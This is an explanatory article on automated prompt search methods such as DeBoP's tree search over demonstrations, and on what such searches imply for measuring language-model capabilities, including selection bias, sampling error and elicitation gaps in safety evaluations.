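# Automated prompt search and what it implies for measuring the capabilities of language models

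## What is a prompt search, and what is a capability evaluation?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People get it to do a task by writing a prompt, which is the text it receives before it answers. Two prompts that ask for the same thing can get very different results from the same model. A prompt search automatically looks for a better prompt by proposing prompts, scoring each one on tasks with known answers, and keeping the best. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it does when first asked. The result depends partly on the prompt used.

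### The parts of a prompt

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) write a prompt as P(x) = I + E + x, where the plus signs mean placing one piece of text after another. I is the instruction, which tells the model what to do and how. E is the demonstrations, which are solved examples for the model to imitate, and x is the question. Only x changes from one question to the next, so a prompt search looks for better versions of I and E.

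Changing these parts of a prompt can change a model's answer, as a small arithmetic problem shows. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more; how many does it have now? A bare prompt contains this question and perhaps a short instruction. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the question follows a demonstration about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The model answered 27 when the demonstration gave only the result, 11. When the demonstration also included the working (two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its own working and reached the correct answer, 9. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought.

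A step plan goes further and fixes the steps by name. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Behavior Optimization*, have the model write a plan as a list of named steps with an empty slot beside each. A demonstration fills in the slots for one solved problem, and the model then fills them in for each new one. For the apple problem, a plan (invented for illustration) could look like this:

| Named step | Demonstration: tennis balls | What the model should write: apples |
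|---|---|---|
| Amount at the start | 5 | 23 |
| Amount taken away | 0 | 20 |
| Amount added | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Answer | 5 − 0 + 6 = 11 | 23 − 20 + 6 = 9 |

The same pattern held over a whole benchmark. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that year, on the MultiArith set of arithmetic word problems. The model solved 17.7% of them when given only the question and 33.8% after eight demonstrations without working. It solved 78.7% with no demonstrations but with the phrase "Let's think step by step" before the answer, and 93.0% after eight demonstrations with working. The model is long obsolete and gains of that size belong to its time, but the figures still show why a study has to state its default prompt, the one in use before any search. The eight worked demonstrations add 75 points over the bare question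 but 14 over the step-by-step phrase.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and showed that a large model could often pick up a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt, which they called few-shot learning. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022 and the step-by-step phrase in May. People found both by trying out prompts by hand. Programs had been adjusting prompts since at least 2020, by paraphrasing short templates or choosing trigger words to put in them, but two systems from 2022 searched over whole instructions. *GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) deleted, swapped, paraphrased and restored phrases in an instruction and kept the edits that raised the score. Some of the highest-scoring instructions were incoherent to a human reader. In November, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou,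 Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, a system in which a language model writes the instructions itself.

### The search problem

Call the language model under measurement the task model, M. Take n questions x₁ to xₙ with right answers y₁ to yₙ, and a scoring rule s that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prompt search looks for

p* = arg max over p of (1/n) · Σᵢ s(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

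The goal is to find the prompt p that gives the task model the highest average score on these n questions, which form the selection set. Each prompt that the program tries is called a candidate, and the model that writes new candidates is called the proposer. In Yang and colleagues' method, the proposer is the task model itself, while other methods use a stronger model.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so methods differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, grows a tree of variants and runs more trials on the branches that have scored well.

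Zhou and colleagues define their goal as finding the instruction with the highest expected score over all questions of the relevant kind. No one can compute that expected score, so their program instead returns the instruction with the highest score on the examples it has. Any search of this type makes the same substitution, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the score of a prompt found by search.

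Prompt search is gradient-free, unlike fine-tuning. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and fine-tuning changes them. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The full list of these effects is called the gradient. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, a lot of computation, and, according to Brown and colleagues, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task.

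A prompt search doesn't change the model's weights. The program only needs to send text, receive text and record a score, so it works through an API, the interface through which a company lets customers use a model without handing it over. Prasad and colleagues gave this as a main reason for their method, noting that OpenAI would fine-tune GPT-3 on a customer's data but didn't give customers access to the weights or gradients. Their search found improvements with as few as 20 scored examples, and it produced text that anyone could read.

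Some methods ask a model to criticise a prompt and call the criticism a "textual gradient". The term can mislead, because these methods compute no derivative and are gradient-free like the rest. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison in its title.

### Searching once for a task, or again for every question

Researchers also use search to improve the program written for a single question, and *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) combines this with prompt search. In that system, GPT-5 wrote database queries and Python functions. Before the test, an optimizer model studied programs that had run correctly and programs that had failed, then rewrote a prompt shared by all tasks, which stayed fixed from then on. During the test, GPT-5 wrote a program for each question, ran it, and revised it after looking at the errors and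 at similar solved examples. Across four benchmarks, the rewritten prompt raised the share of tasks solved by 7.6 points over the initial prompt, and revising individual programs added another 2.0.

Only the first stage is a prompt search. The second stage explores answers to a single question at run time, and it takes many forms. *TextGrad* (2024) describes one form, called "solution optimization", in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer to a single problem, such as one in organic chemistry.

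A prompt search needs questions with known answers, because it ranks candidate prompts by their scores. It runs once, and the result can be reused on any number of new questions. A run-time search has to be repeated for every question, usually without the right answer (the second stage of HERO receives error messages and outputs, but never the reference solution). In a paper, "search" or "optimization" may refer to either, so readers have to check whether the prompt was already fixed when the test began.

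### Selection sets, held-out sets and chance

A search picks a prompt because it did well on the selection set, so its score there is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere. Researchers therefore measure the chosen prompt on a held-out set of tasks that play no part in the search. Yang and colleagues searched on 50 tasks and measured on 100 others. Prasad and colleagues scored candidates on a "score set" of 100 examples and used 300 more per task for their main results. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) chose prompts on 35 to 100 "validation" questions and measured them on 308 to 1,000 others.

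Some studies divide the data further. Lu and colleagues used one set to suggest revisions, a second to accept or reject them, and a third to pick the final prompt. On benchmarks without enough data for three sets, they also used the second set to pick the final prompt.

Even a score on fresh tasks contains chance. Suppose that a model with a given prompt would answer a fraction p of all questions of some kind correctly (p now stands for an accuracy, not for a prompt). Each question in a random sample then behaves like the toss of a biased coin, with variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent questions has the standard error

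√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The measured accuracy will fall within 4 points of the true accuracy about two times in three, and within 8 points about nineteen times in twenty. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 points for a selection set of 50 tasks and 6.8 points for one of 35.

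Published figures agree with the formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.3% on 1,000 questions in a test by Aali and colleagues, who resampled their data to get a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.7 points. The formula gives plus or minus 2.6 points.

Errors of 4 to 7 points are large compared with the differences between decent prompts. When a program compares dozens of prompts on so few tasks, the highest-scoring one was probably lucky as well as good, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

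### What a capability evaluation is for

Some evaluations help a buyer choose between models. Others support decisions about safety, where underrating a model is far worse than overrating it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses tests of dangerous capabilities. The company sets a threshold at the level of skill that would let a model significantly help someone cause severe harm, then measures the model on stand-in tasks related to that skill. If the model does badly, the developers can argue that it lacks the capability and that costly safeguards are unnecessary. An evaluation that underrates the model could therefore lead to the release of a dangerous system without those safeguards.

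A single prompt is a poor basis for that argument. Unless it was a lucky guess, a right answer shows that the model can solve the problem, but a wrong answer shows only that it failed with that prompt. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the model may succeed with a different wording.

One of Kojima and colleagues' tests asked whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Blind guessing should be right about half the time. Text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% when given the bare question. It scored 53.8% when the researchers changed only the closing phrase, which drew out the final answer, replacing it with "The answer is". It scored 91.4% when it reasoned step by step with the original kind of closing phrase. A score of 12.8% on a yes-or-no question cannot measure how well a model keeps track of a coin. Most likely the scoring program often found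 no usable answer in the output.

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release, lists common techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also fine-tune the model. A prompt search automates the writing of prompts. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance under the default prompt and its performance after elicitation. This gap can be large, and AISI cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

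The gap has no fixed upper end, because a tester can always try one more thing. Shah and colleagues instead aim for the score the model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. On that definition, a claim about capability is incomplete unless it specifies how much effort went into raising the score. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) make the same complaint about academic papers, many of which in effect describe a test configuration but present it as a finding about AI. Of the full-text articles they audited on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on.

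Prompt search fits this purpose imperfectly because it maximizes an average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that early warning is better served by measuring the best a system can achieve with ample resources and some help past incidental obstacles, since what is possible only in favourable conditions may soon become common. Prompt search would select a prompt that gains ten easy tasks even if it loses the one hard task that mattered.

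## How does a tree search over demonstrations and step plans work?

DeBoP (Direct Behavior Optimization Paradigm) is a prompt search that looks for one good demonstration. Yang and colleagues designed it for small models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Many other search methods rely on a model to reflect on its mistakes and rewrite its own instructions, which small models do badly. In DeBoP, the task model only writes a few step plans, fills them in on the selection set and makes small edits to the results, while an ordinary program keeps the scores and decides what to edit next. The winning demonstration then goes into the prompt.

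The method has four phases: planning, collecting, tree search and teaching. Yang and colleagues ran it on LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024 with 8 and 3 billion weights, and in part on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All three models are obsolete, so their scores matter less now than the procedure, which involves design choices that anyone building a prompt search faces.

### Planning and collecting

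In the planning phase, the task model reads a few examples of a task and writes a guideline for solving it. It then turns the guideline into a step plan that ends with a slot for the final answer. Yang and colleagues had each model write five plans per task. They set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0.7 so that the five plans would usually differ.

For questions about dates, one plan had five steps: identify the given information, determine the time increment, calculate, verify the date, and give the final answer. One question asks for yesterday's date if today is Christmas Eve of 1937. The model filled in the steps with 24 December 1937, one day back, 23 December 1937, a check of the format, and the letter of the matching option.

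The collecting phase measures the plans. The model fills in each of the five plans for each of the 50 selection tasks, which makes 250 attempts. A plan's accuracy, a, is the share of its 50 attempts that end in the right answer. The program then draws plans at random, with a probability that depends on the square of the accuracy:

P(plan i) = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Suppose there are only two plans, with accuracies of 40% and 60%. The squares are 0.16 and 0.36, so the program draws the weaker plan with probability 0.16/0.52, or 31%, and the stronger one with probability 69%. Without squaring, the probabilities would be 40% and 60%. Squaring favours the better plan but still lets the program sometimes draw the worse one, which is sensible when each accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points.

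For each plan it draws, the program randomly picks one task that the model solved with that plan. The question and its filled-in plan become a starting demonstration. This filter excludes wrong answers but not bad reasoning. On a task with two options, such as spotting which of two statements is sarcastic, half of random guesses pass.

### Tree search in the game of Go

Monte Carlo tree search comes from computer Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a Go player has around 200 possible moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess, so a program can't look through all the ways a game might continue. Programmers also lacked a fast way to judge an unfinished position. In the 1990s, a few of them tried a crude substitute. They played random moves to the end of the game many times and averaged the results. The averages held some information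 about the position, but these programs stayed weak until 2006, when Rémi Coulom combined the random games with a growing tree.

In that tree, each node is a position and each branch is a move. The program repeats four steps, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times:

1. Selection: start at the root, which is the current position, and follow promising branches down to a node that still has untried moves.
2. Expansion: add one of those moves to the tree as a new node.
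3. Simulation: play from the new node to the end of the game, originally with random moves.
4. Back-propagation: go back up to the root, adding the result to the total of every node on the path and adding 1 to its count of visits.

Selection should favor moves that have done well, but it also has to keep trying others, because a move with a poor record after two tries may just have been unlucky. *Learning to Play* illustrates this with slot machines. One pays $10 with probability 0.1, and another pays $1,000 with probability 0.002. After 50 pulls of each, the $10 machine has almost certainly paid something and the $1,000 machine probably hasn't, even though the $1,000 machine pays twice as much per pull on average.

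The usual answer is to give each child node a bonus for being little explored. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the program picks the child z with the highest value of

Q(z)/N(z) + c · √( 2 ln N(parent) / N(z) )

Q(z) is the total reward that has passed through the node and N(z) is its number of visits, so Q(z)/N(z) is its average reward. The square root is the bonus, which shrinks as the program visits the node and grows slowly as it visits others. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets.

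For example, a parent might have 10 visits, with c = 0.5. Child A averages 0.80 over 4 visits, and child B averages 0.70 over 2 visits.

- Child A: 0.80 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 10 / 4) = 0.80 + 0.54 = 1.34
- Child B: 0.70 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 10 / 2) = 0.70 + 0.76 = 1.46

The program visits child B, despite its lower average. If B scores 0.70 again, its bonus falls, the values become 1.35 for A and 1.33 for B, and the program visits A next.

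With c below about 0.22, the program would have chosen A straight away. Yang and colleagues don't report the value they used. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) notes that with a common setting, equivalent to c = √2 here, the search is proven to converge when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rewards in DeBoP can approach 2, so the proof doesn't directly apply.

### Tree search over demonstrations

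Yang and colleagues keep the four steps but apply them to text. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies tree searches with language models by what a node contains. Often a node contains part of a chain of reasoning, and the path from the root gives a solution. In other systems each node is a complete candidate and each branch is a rewrite, so the program looks for the best node and the path to it doesn't matter. DeBoP works this second way, with a whole demonstration at each node. It builds a forest of several trees, each grown from one of the starting demonstrations.

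To expand a node, the program picks one of six edits at random and has the task model carry it out:

| Edit | What the task model has to do |
|---|---|
| Consolidation | Merge steps that belong together |
| Decomposition | Split a step into smaller ones |
| Elaboration | Add detail to the reasoning |
| Pruning | Remove the least important step |
| Resampling | Rework the steps freely |
| Simplification | Shorten and restructure the reasoning |

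The appendix includes the prompts for these edits. Each one contains a description of the task, the demonstration's question and the current filled-in plan. It contains no scores or examples of tasks that the model got wrong, so the task model edits without feedback on the plan's performance, and the search is guided only by the program's choice of which node to edit. Each prompt also includes an instruction to return the plan unchanged if the edit would harm the reasoning, in which case the new node is a copy of its parent.

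Yang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the tree search, so the model always picks its most probable word and the "resampling" is not random. The same edit of the same demonstration should therefore always give the same text, which limits each node to at most six different children.

Simulation is the step that differs most from Go, because there is no game to play out. Instead, the program puts the new demonstration into the prompt and has the task model answer all 50 selection tasks. The prompt begins with general directions and the step plan, followed by the demonstration and then the new question. The demonstration is laid out as an earlier exchange in which the user asked a question and the model replied with the filled-in plan. This is the teaching phase, and the final prompt has the same layout.

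The question in the demonstration came from the 50-task selection set. Unless the program excludes that task from scoring, the model answers it with the solution in its prompt, which can add up to 2 percentage points to the measured accuracy. The published description doesn't mention excluding it. Scoring every candidate on the same 50 tasks also biases the winner's score, for a separate reason that a later section explains.

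DeBoP's program measures each node's demonstration once. The model answers at temperature 0, so measuring it again would give nearly the same result. Later visits pass through the node to reach its edited descendants, whereas in Go, repeated visits make the estimate of a position more precise. The node's average reward in DeBoP therefore describes a family of related demonstrations. It is useful for deciding where to edit next, but it is a poor guide to how good the node's own demonstration is.

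The searches were also far smaller than those used in Go. Yang and colleagues capped them at 50 iterations and added a 20% chance of stopping at each one to save computation. As described, this rule gives an average of five iterations per tree. About one tree in ten would get past ten iterations, and almost none would reach 50. A tree with five edited versions gives the selection formula few options to rank. The forest may compensate for this by including many trees, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many they grew, or how many children a node needs before the search moves to the next level.

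The search had to limit its computation because each new node requires 50 answers from the model. LLaMA3-8B averaged 5.1 seconds per question with its final prompts. At that rate, each node takes about four minutes if the model answers one question at a time.

### A reward for accuracy and speed

The reward for a new demonstration is

Δ = accuracy + exp(−0.5 T)

where accuracy is the share of the 50 selection tasks that the model got right and T is the average time it took per task. Yang and colleagues don't give the unit of T in this formula, but they report all their other timings in seconds. If T is in seconds too, speed counts for a lot.

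The final prompts took 7.3 seconds per question on one task and 3.6 on another. The speed term is exp(−3.65) = 0.026 at 7.3 seconds and exp(−1.8) = 0.165 at 3.6 seconds. The difference of 0.139 is equivalent to 14 points of accuracy. The benefit of a speedup depends on the starting time. Halving the time from 14.6 to 7.3 seconds adds the equivalent of only 2.5 points, while halving it from 3.6 to 1.8 seconds adds 24. At 3.6 seconds, saving about a quarter of a second offsets one more wrong answer out of 50.

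So the search can score a less accurate prompt higher. Suppose the model gets 80% right in 7.3 seconds with one demonstration and 70% right in 3.6 seconds with another. The rewards are 0.826 and 0.865, so the less accurate demonstration scores higher. With the same model and tasks on a graphics card half as fast, both times double, the rewards become 0.801 and 0.727, and the order reverses.

This may be a reasonable trade for someone who wants a quick assistant on cheap hardware, and Yang and colleagues present it as one. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the result to measure ability. A search for the most accurate prompt would drop the speed term or use it only to break ties.

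### Which demonstration wins?

Yang and colleagues write that the search selects the node with the highest accumulated reward in the forest. Elsewhere they use "accumulated reward" for Q, the total that back-propagation builds up. Every reward is positive, and whatever the program adds to a node it also adds to that node's root, so no node can have a higher total than its root. If the program followed the stated rule literally, it would always return a root (barring ties), which is a starting demonstration that none of the six edits has changed. Totals also grow with the number of iterations, so the selected root would tend to be the one whose tree happened to run longest.

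Go programs avoid this problem because they have to choose a move, so they compare only the children of the root. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) describes the two usual rules: take the child with the most visits, or take the one with the best average. *Learning to Play* favours the number of visits, since a high average may rest on very few games. Neither rule works well for finding the best node in the whole tree, because the root has the most visits and a node's average mixes its own reward with those of its descendants.

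A small invented tree shows how much depends on the rule. The program has made two edited versions of a root. It has edited version 1 twice more, with worse results:

| Node | Own reward | Total (Q) | Visits (N) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | not measured | 3.05 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Version 1 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Version 1a | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Version 1b | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
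| Version 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

The root has the highest total reward, version 2 the highest average reward, and version 1 the highest own reward. Own reward is the natural criterion for picking a prompt because it measures the demonstration that will go into the prompt.

Yang and colleagues probably didn't follow the rule literally. They found that adding the tree search raised accuracy on every task they checked, which would be surprising if the edits never reached the final prompt (though choosing a better root could help a little). The appendix prints the prompts for each phase but gives no further rule for choosing the winner, and the overview diagram only mentions selecting the "best node". For anyone repeating the work, the public code repository named in the paper is a better source for the rule than the paper's own sentence.

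### Results on seven tasks

The test tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when its makers assembled it in 2022. Yang and colleagues used seven of them, with 100 test questions each. They compared DeBoP with direct prompting, with hand-written chain-of-thought demonstrations, and with two other automatic methods. StrategyLLM divides the work of writing and testing strategies among four agents, and Self-Discover has the model assemble its own reasoning structure. These are the scores of LLaMA3-8B in percent, with GPT-3.5 for reference:

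| Task | Direct | Chain of thought | StrategyLLM | Self-Discover | DeBoP | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 52 | 62 | 32 | 72 | 83 | 79 |
| Date understanding | 32 | 59 | 41 | 50 | 84 | 85 |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | 49 | 68 | 69 | 53 | 76 | 67 |
| Disambiguation (pronouns) | 42 | 63 | 63 | 57 | 70 | 63 |
| Logical deduction | 51 | 75 | 57 | 53 | 87 | 80 |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 76 | 95 | 78 | 63 | 82 | 86 |
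| Movie recommendation | 61 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 74 | 74 |
| Mean | 51.9 | 69.7 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 79.4 | 76.3 |

DeBoP gave LLaMA3-8B its best score on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, hyperbaton, the hand-written demonstrations scored 13 points higher, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the care taken in writing them.

The gain is 27.5 points over direct prompting but 9.7 over the hand-written demonstrations, which needed no search. The lead of more than 20 points over StrategyLLM and Self-Discover is less impressive because, on average, both did much worse than the hand-written demonstrations.

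The smaller model, LLaMA3.2-3B, gained less. It averaged 66.1% with DeBoP, 58.4% with chain of thought and 48.3% with direct prompting. (These are averages of the individual task scores. The printed means for the two baselines differ slightly, at 58.1% and 49.4%.) On hyperbaton the 3B model scored 59% with DeBoP's full search, 11 points below the 70% it scored with direct prompting, which uses no search.

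Yang and colleagues also report that DeBoP cuts computation time by about 60% compared with the other automatic methods. This figure covers only the time needed to answer a question with the finished prompt (5.1 seconds, against 13.1 for StrategyLLM and 13.9 for Self-Discover), not the time spent searching for that prompt.

### How much of the gain comes from the search?

The DeBoP prompt differs from the baselines in several ways: it imposes a step plan, it contains one demonstration where the hand-written prompts contain three, and that demonstration has been through a tree search. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues tested reduced versions of the method on four tasks (penguins, dates, snarks and logical deduction). One version had the model fill in a step plan with no demonstration. Another added a demonstration from the collecting phase but skipped the tree search. Accuracy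 rose when they added the demonstration and again when they added the tree search, for both LLaMA models on all four tasks.

These results appear only in a plot. For the 8B model, the printed scale runs from 65% to 85%, so the step plan alone must have brought it above 60% on all four tasks. Its average on the same tasks was 46% with direct prompting and 82.5% with the full method. The step plan therefore accounts for at least 14 of the 36.5 points, and the demonstration and the tree search share the remainder, at most about 22 points. This means that part of the 27.5-point average gain came from the step plan, which is a fill-in form, and not from tree search.

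Another experiment tested whether more demonstrations would help. With three correctly solved examples in the prompt instead of one, the 8B model fell from 83% to 64% on penguins and from 84% to 66% on dates. Both drops are about three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to come from chance variation in the test questions. Yang and colleagues attribute them to the longer prompt, which they think small models handle poorly. They didn't test that explanation, and it doesn't fit well with their finding that the same model did better with three hand-written demonstrations than with direct prompting.

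A simpler explanation may be that the search had optimized a single demonstration, and nobody had searched for a good set of three. On the two tasks, three demonstrations in DeBoP's format scored 64% and 66%, not far above the 62% and 59% for three hand-written ones. Most of DeBoP's advantage over hand-written examples on these tasks therefore disappeared when the prompt differed from the exact one the search had selected.

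### How solid are the numbers?

DeBoP's overall 9.7-point lead over chain of thought is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. With 100 questions on each of seven tasks, DeBoP's mean has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the lead is roughly four times the standard error of the difference.

Chance in the search is harder to rule out. It affects how the plans are written, which starting demonstrations are drawn, which edits are chosen and when the search stops. Yang and colleagues used one fixed random seed to draw their questions and report one result per task, so they don't show how much results vary across repeated searches. A second search might have found a demonstration that scored 5 points higher or lower, and there is no way to tell from the published figures.

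A more specific problem is that the penguin scores don't come from a properly held-out set. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists 146 penguin questions in BIG-Bench Hard. A selection set of 50 and a test set of 100 need 150, so at least four questions must be in both. If the researchers drew the two sets independently, the overlap would be around 34. The penguin task also appears in every follow-up experiment.

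The default prompt is unclear as well. In the main text, direct prompting means giving the model solved questions without the working, but in the appendix the same scores are labelled "zero-shot", which means no solved questions. The timings fit the appendix better. Direct prompting took 6.5 seconds per penguin question and chain of thought took 4.3, although a model that imitates one-letter answers should finish well before one that writes out its reasoning. If direct prompting contained no examples, part of the 27.5-point gain comes from including any demonstration at all.

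### The comparison with GPT-3.5

Yang and colleagues state in the abstract that small models with DeBoP surpass GPT-3.5 on most tasks. With DeBoP, LLaMA3-8B beat GPT-3.5 on four of the seven tasks, tied on one and lost on two, averaging 79.4% against 76.3%. They took the GPT-3.5 scores from OpenCompass, an outside leaderboard, so they didn't test the two models side by side on the same 100 questions. The four wins were by 4 to 9 points, or between one and about two standard errors of DeBoP's score on each task.

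The larger problem is that only one side had a search. Yang and colleagues also ran DeBoP on GPT-3.5 for two tasks, and tried each model with demonstrations that the other models had produced. Each cell gives the accuracy on penguins, then on dates:

| Source of the demonstration | LLaMA3-8B answering | LLaMA3.2-3B answering | GPT-3.5 answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DeBoP) | 52 / 32 | 44 / 42 | 79 / 85 |
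| LLaMA3-8B | 83 / 84 | 62 / 55 | 81 / 76 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 72 / 72 | 67 / 74 | 85 / 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 / 62 | 40 / 25 | 85 / 91 |

With its own searched demonstrations, GPT-3.5 scored 85% on penguins and 91% on dates, ahead of LLaMA3-8B at 83% and 84%. The small model beats the large one on these two tasks only when the search is run for the small model alone. The search shrank the gap from 27 points to 2 on penguins and from 53 to 7 on dates. This is more interesting than the claim in the abstract, because it suggests that much of the original gap came from how the small model responded to its prompt.

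In the table, every model did best with its own demonstrations, apart from a tie for GPT-3.5 on penguins. This doesn't support the "strong cross-model generalization" that Yang and colleagues also see in these figures. LLaMA3.2-3B, the weakest model, scored 40% and 25% with demonstrations from the strongest, less than it scored without DeBoP. In the other direction, GPT-3.5 dropped from 85% to 76% on dates with LLaMA3-8B's demonstrations. A tester who searches for a prompt on one model and reuses it on another may therefore underrate the second model.

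In the appendix, Yang and colleagues also test a version of the 8B model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. It scored 81% on both tasks with no demonstrations and no search, close to what DeBoP achieved with the original model, and 89% and 85% with three hand-written demonstrations. Without demonstrations it took 17.9 and 24.5 seconds per question, compared with 7.3 and 3.6 for DeBoP. Fine-tuning had trained it to work through a problem step by step without a form to fill in. Yang and colleagues left a DeBoP search on that model to future work, so their results don't show how much a searched step plan adds when a model already reasons this way.

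## What other methods search for prompts automatically?

Prompt searches differ in what they vary, which model proposes the changes, how they choose what to try next, and how many model calls they need. DeBoP's tree search over demonstrations is one combination of these choices.

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE, 2022) has a model guess instructions from solved examples and keeps the ones that score best. Optimization by Prompting (OPRO), introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), also shows the model earlier instructions with their scores, so it can try to improve on them.

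Most later methods have a more careful rule for choosing which candidate to develop, or they show the proposer what went wrong, or both.

### Other tree searches

*PromptAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree in which each node is an instruction and each branch is feedback based on mistakes. To make a branch, the program tries the current instruction on five training questions and collects the wrong answers. From these, the proposer generates feedback explaining why the instruction led to the errors and listing what to improve. In a second call, the proposer receives this feedback and all the earlier instructions on the path, and writes a new instruction. The task model was GPT-3.5 and the proposer was GPT-4, both now obsolete.

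One task was to pick out disease names in biomedical sentences. With a one-line instruction, the task model returned "c2 deficiency gene" where the right answer was "c2 deficiency". After several rounds, the instruction said to leave out genes and inheritance patterns, and warned that "locus" refers to a place on the genome. The test score (F1, which penalizes both missed names and wrong ones) rose from 0.521 to 0.645.

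PromptAgent searches further ahead than DeBoP. In each of 12 iterations, it continues down the tree, writing three or six new instructions at each level and following the best one, until it reaches a depth limit or an early-stopping rule applies. It then returns the best instruction on the path with the highest average score. In one set of tests, the default settings produced 36 to 55 instructions per search. The program scores each instruction on 60 to 200 tasks, so a search takes roughly 2,000 to 11,000 calls to the task model, plus the proposer's calls. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the settings and used the best-scoring one for each set of tasks, which adds to the total number of calls.

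They also tested whether the tree itself helps by replacing it with simpler searches that could explore the same number of prompts. Tree search averaged 75.4% over five tasks, compared with 69.8% for a greedy search that always develops the latest best prompt and 63.5% for one round of random proposals. The 5.6-point lead over greedy search is about twice its standard error, and one of the five tasks had only 40 test questions. The penguin result is also uncertain. The main results list 87.3% for tree search on that task, but a table on the exploration constant lists 70.0% at the default value, which would put it behind greedy search. The difference may come from a misprint or from a second search that did worse.

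When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the proposer, the search still achieved between 62% and 80% of the gain on the three tasks tested.

The next two methods use the same algorithm for something further from a prompt search. HiAR-ICL, described by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Examples*, searches over ways of reasoning. It has five actions: analyse the problem, take one step, write a full chain of thought, divide the problem into parts, and check and revise. For each of 200 training problems, the program grows a tree of solutions in which each branch is one of these actions. It needs no right answers, because the reward is how strongly repeated attempts agree with each other. It then picks the path with the highest value of

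0.95 × reward − 0.05 × number of actions

so an extra action has to raise the reward by about 0.053 to be worth taking. The program throws away the text of the solutions and stores only the sequences of actions, such as "analyse, take one step, write a chain of thought". It labels each of these "thought cards" with the average number of conditions in the problems it came from. For a new question, it picks the five cards with the closest number of conditions and has the task model write solutions that follow them. A second model scores the solutions, and the top three vote.

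An experiment with LLaMA3-8B helps separate the effect of the cards from that of making several attempts. HiAR-ICL averaged 75.6% on four benchmarks. Replacing the cards with random sequences of actions lowered the average to 65.2%, about the same as a vote among four ordinary chains of thought (66%). Assigning real cards to questions at random gave an average of 70.6%. So about half of the 10-point difference came from having sensible sequences and half from matching them to the question.

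Wu and colleagues emphasize that Qwen2.5-7B with HiAR-ICL scored 80.6% on the MATH benchmark, above GPT-4o's 77.2%. As in the comparison between DeBoP and GPT-3.5, only the small model used the method. When GPT-4o also used HiAR-ICL, it scored 84.8%.

*DAWN-ICL* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses no labelled examples. The task model answers the test questions one at a time, and each answered question, paired with the model's own unverified answer, can become a demonstration for later ones. An early mistake can mislead the model later, and n questions have n! possible orders, so the method uses a tree search to find a good order. Each node in the tree is the set of questions answered so far, each branch is the next question, and the reward is the model's confidence in its answer. The program makes five passes through the questions and combines the answers.

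The order of the questions does seem to matter. On a mixture of questions from many tasks, an earlier method that reuses answers in this way scored 1 to 5 points higher with all four models when it finished one task before starting the next than when it took the questions in random order. The evidence for tree search in particular is weaker. It averaged 62.8% on seven tasks, compared with 62.9% for beam search, which develops several good orders side by side, and 59.2% for a single greedy pass. Tree search took about a third as long as beam search because it stored and reused earlier answers, but nearly five times as long as the greedy pass.

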